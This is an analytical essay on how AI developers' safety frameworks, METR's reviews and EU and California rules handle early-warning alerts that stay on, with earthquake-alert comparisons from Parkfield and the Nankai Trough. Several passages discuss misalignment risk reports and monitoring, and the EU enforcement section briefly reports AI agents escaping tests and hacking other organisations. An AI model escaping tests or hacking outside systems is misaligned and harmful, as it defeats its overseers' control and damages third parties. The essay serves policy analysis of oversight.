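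A bigger worry about permanent safeguards is that people stop checking them. A blog post about the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a gap in the classifiers (the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content) that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The gap lasted eleven months, most of the time that ASL-3 had been in use. Anthropic therefore revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to nothing worse than "low". A company that relies on safeguards instead of on knowing what its model can do has to test those safeguards regularly, just as Google has to test its models while an alert is on.

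### High and Critical at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

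In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described its decision as precautionary. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. OpenAI monitored use automatically, sent suspicious requests to an older model,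 and set up a programme to give vetted defenders fuller access.

OpenAI has no formal alert threshold below its High capability level. It gave its warnings in system cards, the documents on tests and safeguards that it publishes with new models. In February 2025 it wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, and it applied the High safeguards about five months later. In November 2025 it wrote that it expected models to reach the High level for cybersecurity soon, and it applied those safeguards 11 weeks later. Anthropic's warning period before Opus 4 was about three months. These periods are all far shorter than Google's 17 months, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic act on weaker evidence. Their warnings therefore have less time to become outdated.

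Applying the higher level early only helps if people agree on what that level includes. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards its framework requires at its High level, particularly those that guard against the model acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that can also work on their own for long periods. A company that adopts a level as a precaution may be tempted to adopt only the convenient parts.

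The phrase "treated as High" also covers both a model that might just have reached the level and one that is far past it. If OpenAI treats five models in a row as High, readers cannot tell from the label whether the fifth is any closer than the first to Critical, the next point at which the framework's requirements change.

### What warns of the next level

Anthropic's original 2023 policy addressed this by calling for a sixfold buffer in scaling between the models the company had tested and a dangerous one. It also committed the company to defining the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic later gave up both, as the change history in its current policy records.

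In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to predict the right size. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish that buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. In the same revision, it lengthened the test interval from three months to six, or to a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) if that came first. Its staff had found that three months left too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025, two months before it turned on ASL-3, it dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which is rather late for a reassessment.

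These are honest reasons, and a precise buffer is of little use if nobody can measure it. But Anthropic ended up with strong safeguards for one level and no fixed point at which to start preparing for the next.

Anthropic had trouble applying its AI R&D-4 threshold, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. For a model that crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to report on this risk for all new frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it wrote a report for Opus 4.6.

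Writing the report early follows the approach Anthropic took with Opus 4, which is to do what the higher level requires when in doubt. This works less well for a risk report than for a filter. A filter blocks questions about weapons whether or not anyone knows how dangerous the model is, but a risk report can be no better than Anthropic's understanding of the model, so writing it early does not remove the doubt that prompted it.

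Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. In the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly related to automation. Anthropic adjusted the wording in April and again in July. Under the current wording, the threshold would not be crossed if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed constant. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

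The new threshold may be closer to the outcome people fear, humans losing control of AI development. It is also much higher than the one Anthropic was struggling to rule out. The company says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which would be much like Google's alert threshold.

### The 2026 policy and its calendar

The February 2026 rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not unconditionally promise that Anthropic will follow those recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic reasons that if careful companies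 paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant.

Anthropic also stopped listing required controls for future levels, which it had found too rigid. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. It publishes its plans for better safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, points out that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments.

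Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the new policy abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That defense has some merit, since nobody in 2023 could have listed the right controls for 2026. But a company is most tempted by flexibility when a threshold becomes hard to rule out, and that is when Anthropic rewrote its research threshold.

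Anthropic's current rules replace its old commitments with a reporting schedule. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Each regular report must discuss how the company's safeguards have changed and whether it missed any of its goals.

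A reporting schedule requires the company to reassess publicly even if no new alert has tripped. Google's framework has no such requirement for an alert that stays on. Anthropic published its first two reports in February and August 2026, roughly the longest interval it allows itself.

### METR's reviews

A regular reassessment is useful only if it could reach an unfavourable conclusion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reassessments.

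Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) on eight claims. These include claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably catch or limit many kinds of harm. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

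Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities at the time, rather than the adequacy of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

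This agreement is fairly damning. Limited capability is the one reason for calling the risk low that each new model weakens. If the method might not detect a higher risk, the risk could still be rated "low" every six months after that had stopped being true, and the schedule would only produce a well-documented standing alert.

Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The report covered models as of 15 July, but the review appeared on 20 October, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.

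METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low too, but it found parts of Anthropic's argument weak and was partly reassured by weeks of public use without serious incidents.

In May, METR (2026) wrote that, based only on the evidence in the February report's section on automated research, it would probably have disagreed with that section's conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

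Later evidence is good evidence about an old model, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release Opus 4.6 and will not have it when it decides whether to release its next model.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" at the time. Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, much like Google's older hacking challenges, so the company and its reviewer could reasonably disagree about whether the same models had triggered a warning.

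Outsiders can do little to settle this. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is sensible if one fears a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

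Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If so, a report's conclusions may not hold for the three to six months until the next one.

### Holds with a date on them

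In November 2026, Amodei announced measures that do not require anyone to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment. He also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

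Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment than it had at the time. He wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. In September, by contrast, Cotra had reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some training after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved.

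Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these holds would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave these median delays, with high uncertainty:

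| Hold | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. This is a fair way to judge the delay if the aim is to slow AI down, but Amodei's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training began, and all six weeks could be useful for that.

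Lifland liked the waiting periods and wanted longer ones. He was more sceptical of Amodei's wish to block models that reach a given capability without matching improvements in safety, and preferred limits on how much computing power companies use for AI research. An inspector can check such limits without having to determine what a model can do.

The 14-day wait can also end before anyone has learned anything, because it ends on the fifteenth day unless the company finds a reason to extend it. Anthropic's pretraining delay partly avoids this problem. It had a purpose as well as a minimum length, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. But he did not publish a standard of security or alignment that Anthropic would have to meet before it starts training in January.

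## Reassessment duties in the EU code of practice and California law

Anthropic wrote its own reporting schedule and can change it. European and Californian rules also require developers to reassess their models, on terms the developers do not fully control. Neither set of rules mentions an alert that stays on. They mostly require reassessment after a change, such as a new model or a serious incident, or on a set date.

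### Risk tiers and trigger points in the EU code

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for models that pose "systemic risks", including large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. In practice these are models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a detailed way to comply. They may also comply by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By March 2026 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

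Measure 4.1 of the code requires developers to define *tiers*, which work much like Google's thresholds, for each of the main risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do. At least one must be higher than the model has reached, so a developer whose model reaches the highest tier has to add another. Google may now have to do this, because it appears to have no cyber level above the CCL that Argon may have reached.

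Measure 1.1 also requires developers to forecast, with reasons, when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far. This would be useful during a long alert, because a developer that keeps its forecast up to date, as the code requires, would have to replace a date that no longer holds and justify the new one. Google, for example, warned that a model might reach the cyber CCL within months, but a year later it still placed its models below that level.

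Between full assessments, developers must run lighter tests, which can be automated, at *trigger points* (Measure 1.2). Each developer chooses its own trigger points and explains the choice. Trigger points can depend on factors such as time, the computing power used in training or who has access to the model. Depending on the results, the developer may have to look more closely or start a full assessment.

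METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template built mainly on the code and partly on California's law, shows what this could look like. Its trigger points include:

- each doubling of effective compute
- the end of each phase of post-training (the training that follows the main run)
- the moments before new teams get access to the model or the model gets new tools
- new capabilities on benchmarks.

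A company that follows this list would test its models many times during a long alert, but no item on the list covers an alert that is already active. METR's template has a blank where the developer should justify its trigger points, and METR does not claim that the template would make the risk acceptable.

METR's August 2025 draft also has a sample cyber tier. A model reaches it if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Outsiders could check this threshold much more easily than Google's "severe scale". The threshold also measures reliability, unlike Google's count of solved challenges.

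### When a developer must update its model report

Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the code must complete a full assessment and write a *model report* for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail (Measure 7.2). It must include all relevant test results (Measure 7.3). If Google has followed the code it signed, the AI Office has the cyber scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro that are missing from the public model card. The public gets only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk (Measure 10.2).

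Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". The examples are:

- one of the conditions that the developer listed has come true
- the model's capabilities, tools or uses have changed materially
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
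- new developments suggest that the tests were misleading or the assessment was wrong.

The developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this, but if it is changing the model itself, it must finish before releasing the change.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable public models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model has not changed since the last report, they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

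The exception for unchanged models matters most here, because six months can pass with the alert still on and no duty to write a new report. Under the exception for models that are no riskier, a developer can use any model released before the code's publication in July 2025 as the safe point of comparison, provided it knows the older model well and has no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks unacceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro could apparently qualify, even though it had tripped Google's cyber alert.

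Developers must also assess their whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works (Measure 1.3). A material change in a model's capabilities is one such reason.

### Whether a standing alert is itself a trigger

Under the code, a new alert can oblige a developer to reassess. If the developer's model report lists reaching the alert threshold as a condition that would undermine the report's conclusion, the developer has to write a new report when the alert trips. In it, the developer will presumably argue that the risk is acceptable with the alert on. The new report then assumes the alert is on, so another year of the same alert would not undermine its conclusion.

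A developer could prevent this by putting a time limit in the report, for example by stating that its justification lapses if the alert is still on after six months. The code allows such a limit but does not require one.

Measure 4.2 comes closest to a rule for standing alerts. It requires developers to act before proceeding if the risks are unacceptable, or if they are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". They must then restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks. Google's May 2025 warning seems to be such a case.

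However, Measure 4.2 is about risk, and a model with a dangerous capability may still pose an acceptable risk if its safeguards are good enough. Google could have replied that its safeguards would be ready in time. The code also lets each developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it has to justify them.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The EU duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models for testing, require developers to reduce a risk, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that it can also order a model off the market. So developers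 choose their own response to an alert, but a regulator that finds it inadequate may be able to order a different one.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies received them.

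In October the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations might open that month or in January. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, because the act exempts research (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

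The companies themselves disclosed the accidents in these cases. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. A regulator in that position would struggle to notice that an alert had been on for too long unless the model reports made it obvious. It may also lack the staff to read those reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

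### What SB 53 requires in California

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. The framework must include the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the developer must publish any modification within 30 days (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*). The developer must also review the framework at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

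The 30-day rule could reveal that a company had quietly raised an alert threshold. It might not reveal a change to the threshold for Google's cyber alert, which is unpublished, because Google could presumably change it without changing the framework.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report, which can be part of a model card, must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. A California Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

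Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and give the office in writing. This is useful because companies often use their strongest models internally long before releasing them. But the law does not clearly require a new assessment each quarter, only a summary of any assessment made. Google's cyber alert is mainly about outsiders misusing a model, so these summaries might never mention it. They are also exempt from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them.

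New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Sixteen months under these rules

Suppose a developer released its best model on 15 March 2025, the model tripped an alert that day, and the alert was still on at the end of July 2026. Suppose also that the EU code and SB 53 applied throughout and that the developer published its framework on the day of the release. The table shows when each rule would have required a new judgment or report, first if the developer released nothing else, and then if its later releases followed the dates on Google's model cards. The table treats the May 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro as a material change.

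| Rule | No further releases | Further releases on Google's dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: full assessment before release | 15 March 2025 | 15 March, 9 May, 1 August and 18 November 2025; 19 February, 19 May and 21 July 2026 |
| EU code: six-month report update | 15 September 2025 and 15 March 2026, but only if the model had changed | Probably never |
| EU code: framework assessment | By 15 March 2026 | By 15 March 2026 |
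| SB 53: transparency report | 15 March 2025 | With each of the seven releases |
| SB 53: framework review | By 15 March 2026 | By 15 March 2026 |
| SB 53: summary of internal-use assessments | 15 June, 15 September and 15 December 2025; 15 March and 15 June 2026 | The same dates |

The six-month rule has little effect in either case. With no further releases, the developer could skip both updates as long as it did not change the model. On Google's release dates, the update after the May version would have fallen due on 9 November 2025, but a more capable model came out nine days later, within the month that the code allows. Later models either were followed by more capable ones within six months or had not reached their six-month date by the end of July.

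The lighter tests do not appear in the table because their dates depend on the trigger points that the developer picked.

A developer on Google's schedule would have made seven full assessments in 16 months and could have reached the same conclusion each time. No rule would have required it to decide whether the alert threshold was still in the right place, run its older models through the new tests, or set a deadline for its safeguards to meet some standard. It could also have released every model whose risk it judged acceptable.

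A duty to reassess does not by itself require a developer to change anything. The EU code requires action if the developer finds the risk unacceptable, and SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks. In both cases, developers judge themselves against standards they wrote.

### Who should choose the response

There are good reasons to leave the response to developers. They know their models best, and the right safeguards change quickly. The EU code of practice calls finding the best safety methods "an evolving challenge" and supports recognising alternatives that work at least as well. It also says that developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Anthropic's experience supports caution about prescribing a response, since the company had to abandon a fixed safety buffer it had chosen for itself.

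Strict consequences could also discourage developers from using early-warning alerts. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a separate alert threshold below the level at which strong safeguards become necessary. If the law delayed a release every time such an alert tripped, developers would have a reason to set the threshold very high or drop the alert.

The objection is that developers choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and then decide whether the results are acceptable, while a delay costs them money. The code's drafters also endorse precaution where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, as when an indicator has stayed tripped for months and its test is no longer informative.

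Events in 2026 strengthened the case that existing duties were not enough. SB 53 did not cover the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the incident it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). After such an incident, a company has its own reasons to sound cooperative, but OpenAI's request still makes the existing duties harder to defend as sufficient.

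The argument for flexibility is convincing for the choice of safeguards, but it is a much weaker reason not to require a developer to explain, by a fixed date, why an alert is still on and what would end it. Developers can give that explanation without any advance in the science of testing.

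## Earthquake alerts that end on a set date: Parkfield and the Nankai Trough

Seismologists in California and Japan have built alerts that lapse after three days or a week unless the instruments detect something new. No AI framework or law described so far sets an end date for an alert. In the seismologists' systems, the *default action* (what happens if nobody decides before the deadline) is that the alert ends.

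### The forecast and the four levels

Parkfield is a town of about 34 people, almost on top of the San Andreas fault, halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Moderate earthquakes struck it in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), Bakun and Lindh forecast that the next one, of about magnitude 6, would come before 1993. Roeloffs and Langbein report in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California* that the forecast gave this a 95% chance. The US Geological Survey (USGS) and the state of California each contributed $1 million to install instruments throughout the area.

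The past earthquakes also suggested a way to warn people shortly beforehand. In both 1934 and 1966, a smaller shock, called a *foreshock*, came 17 minutes before the main one. Seismologists can't tell a foreshock from an ordinary small earthquake until they see whether a larger one follows, but they can estimate how often a shock of a given size in that spot will turn out to be a foreshock.

USGS wrote a response plan on this basis in 1986 and revised it in 1987. The plan is an *escalation schedule*, a rule fixed in advance that sets what must be done, by whom and by when, as an alert rises or persists. The table lists the main triggers in the 1986 text. The earthquakes in it are those under Middle Mountain, where seismologists expected the main shock to start. *Creep* is slow slip of the fault without an earthquake.

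| Level | Earthquakes | Creep | Minimum chance of the magnitude 6 shock within 72 hours | Who learns of it, in addition to those at lower levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | One of magnitude 1.5, or two of 1.0 within 72 hours | Over 0.25 mm in a week, continuing for more than 10 days | 0.68% | The project's scientists and their branch chiefs |
| C | One of magnitude 2.5, or two of 1.5 within 72 hours | Over 0.5 mm in an hour at two or more sites | 2.8% | The head of the USGS earthquake office |
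| B | One of magnitude 3.5, or two of 2.5 within 72 hours | Over 5 mm in 72 hours at Middle Mountain | 11% | The director of USGS and California's state geologist |
| A | One of magnitude 4.5, or two of 3.5 within 72 hours | Over 0.5 mm an hour for 6 to 10 hours | 37% | California's Office of Emergency Services, which warns the public |

By 1992, USGS was also telling the state emergency office about B and C alerts.

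An alert at any level lapsed after 72 hours. USGS admitted that it had too little data to determine the right period, and chose 72 hours mainly because the foreshocks of the 1934 earthquake had lasted 67 hours.

New signals could extend an alert or raise its level. For example, two D alerts from different kinds of instrument made a C. After a few years, the scientists noticed that creep and a change in the water level of a nearby well often occurred together, and they stopped counting the pair as two independent warnings. USGS's alert log marks the pair as a "familiar combination".

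The log also shows that the 72-hour rule did not end an alert while the signal continued. In 1986, creep at one ranch kept a D alert on from 25 October to 4 December.

### Where the 37% came from

The plan's formula gives a magnitude 4.5 shock about a 19% chance of being a foreshock. USGS assumed that the hourly risk of the main shock would then decay exponentially, halving about every 33 hours, so 79% of the main shocks that do follow would come within the first 72 hours. The chance that the earthquake comes before the alert lapses is therefore 15%.

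The rest came from the long-term forecast. USGS thought the earthquake was due, and put its daily probability at the start of 1986 at about 3.25 times the historical average. A 15% chance is odds of about 0.18 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 3.25 gives 0.58 to 1, or 37%. More than half of the 37% in the public warning therefore depended on the forecast that the earthquake would come before 1993.

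USGS called these figures order-of-magnitude estimates, and for signals other than earthquakes it had "no sound statistical basis" for any probability. After the forecast had failed, Lindh and Lim recalculated the chance after a magnitude 5 shock as 18% in *A Clarification, Correction, and Updating of Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Scenarios* (1995). *Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California, Revisited* (1998) also gave lower figures than the original ones, but questioned how useful its own numbers were because their range was so wide.

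### Three days in October 1992

At 10:28 p.m. on Monday 19 October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck under Middle Mountain. Eighteen minutes later, USGS told the state emergency office of a B alert, and six minutes after that it raised the alert to A. Eight minutes later, the office was broadcasting the alert to local governments. This timeline comes from *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, a review by a working group of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council.

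*Social Response to the First "A" Alert of the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction* (Fitzpatrick and O'Brien, 1992) reports what Colorado State University sociologists found when they arrived during the alert. Fire departments with paid crews moved their engines outdoors in case the firehouses collapsed. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant stopped moving fuel for the full 72 hours. Schools held drills, and people in Coalinga, which an earthquake had wrecked in 1983, bought up the water and batteries. Most counties closed their emergency centres within 24 to 36 hours but kept staff on standby. The main electricity company did nothing special, reasoning that it couldn't know in advance what would break.

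The estimated chance fell to 15% by Wednesday morning and to about 5% by Thursday morning, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The alert lapsed at about 10:30 that night. USGS and the state held a news conference to make sure the media reported the alert's end as well as its beginning. The following Sunday, more small earthquakes set off a B alert, which also lapsed.

The published odds fell partly because the alert had a deadline. The 5% on Thursday morning was the chance of an earthquake in the half-day or so that the alert still had to run. For the 72 hours after the alert lapsed, the plan's formula still gives a chance of about 10%, close to level B. USGS stepped down to level D before the risk, on the plan's own assumptions, had returned to its base level. During the alert, a USGS scientist had told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that if nothing happened, "we just go back to base-level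 status".

Fitzpatrick and O'Brien found no sign that people felt the scientists had cried wolf. Most people they talked to saw the alert as an honest attempt at an imprecise science. Their sample was small and informal, the two researchers left five days after the alert ended, and the region had already seen seven years of leaflets and news coverage about the forecast. Fire and police commanders called the alert a useful drill, while the people who had to move the equipment tended to call it a nuisance.

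### The forecast expires too

USGS counted an A alert as a false alarm if the earthquake did not come within 72 hours. Since the probability of an earthquake in that time was 37%, nearly two in three A alerts should be false alarms. NEPEC's working group thought this was a flaw in the scale, because people assume that the highest level means the event is likely. It suggested a new scale from I to V, on which the old A would be only the second level.

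A magnitude 4.8 shock set off the second A alert in November 1993, and again no larger earthquake followed. USGS's 1986 plan had predicted one or two unnecessary public warnings if the earthquake did not occur before 1993. Two false alarms are also consistent with a 37% chance of the earthquake after each alert, since at that rate two alerts would both be false about 40% of the time.

The lower levels look worse. From 1985 to May 2001, USGS logged 2 A alerts, 4 B, 57 C and 181 D, and the magnitude 6 earthquake followed none of them. If the alerts had been independent and each had the minimum probability for its level, the chance of them all missing would have been about 1.4%. Many of the alerts overlapped, which makes the misses less surprising, but the original probabilities were probably too high. Nobody could have worked this out from a single alert that stayed on for 16 years, but each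 of these alerts ended, so people could score it as a separate forecast.

The long-term forecast also had an end date, which proved useful. As the end of 1992 approached without an earthquake, NEPEC set up its working group to ask whether the basis for the forecast had been wrong. The group concluded that the model was too simple, estimated the chance of the earthquake at about 10% a year, and recommended continuing the experiment with regular outside review, which it had lacked. For AI alerts, a missed date like this would be called a *reassessment trigger*, an event or date that requires an organisation to assess the risk again.

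The magnitude 6 earthquake came in September 2004, more than a decade late. No magnitude 5 foreshock preceded it, and the instruments detected nothing that would have justified a warning. Scientists have since reexamined the data. Pappas reports in *Part of the San Andreas fault may be gearing up* that one measure of how the ground weakens seismic waves became much less variable in 2003 and had been very low again since 2021. An alert based on it would have stayed on for years, with no clear point to end it.

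### One week on the Nankai Trough

At the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another. The Cabinet Office's *Preparedness for Nankai Trough Major Earthquakes*, a chapter of a Japanese government white paper, gives a 70% to 80% chance of a great earthquake there within 30 years, or about 1 in 1,000 in any week. These earthquakes sometimes come in pairs. In 1854 the second came about 32 hours after the first, while the 1944 earthquake was followed by another in 1946.

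When something unusual happens along the trough, the Japan Meteorological Agency consults a panel of experts. It can issue "extra information" about two hours later at the earliest, at one of two levels. The higher level is a warning and the lower is an advisory, though official translations of the names vary.

| Trigger | First week | Second week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 8.0 or more on the plate boundary | Warning: people who could not escape in time if another earthquake came must evacuate | Advisory: check preparations | Normal life, with caution |
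| Magnitude 7.0 to 8.0 on the boundary, or 7.0 or more elsewhere in the zone or close to it | Advisory: check preparations, evacuate voluntarily if necessary | Normal life, with caution | Normal life, with caution |
| Unusual slow slip between the plates | Advisory: check preparations | Advisory until the slip has stopped | Normal life, with caution |

The measures for slow slip have no fixed time limit because there is no clear moment to start counting from. They continue until the plates have been quiet for as long as the slip lasted, so after ten days of slip, people wait for ten quiet days. This sets a time limit without requiring anyone to predict how long the slip will last.

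The agency issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. Some seaside towns closed their beaches at the height of the holiday season, bullet trains slowed on part of the main line, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia. On 15 August, with no abnormal activity along the trough, the government told people they could return to normal life. The Japan Times (2024) reported that officials told residents to stay alert even after the advisory ended. Japan first used a similar one-week advisory for its northern Pacific coast in December 2025, after a strong earthquake off Aomori, and that week also passed without a great earthquake.

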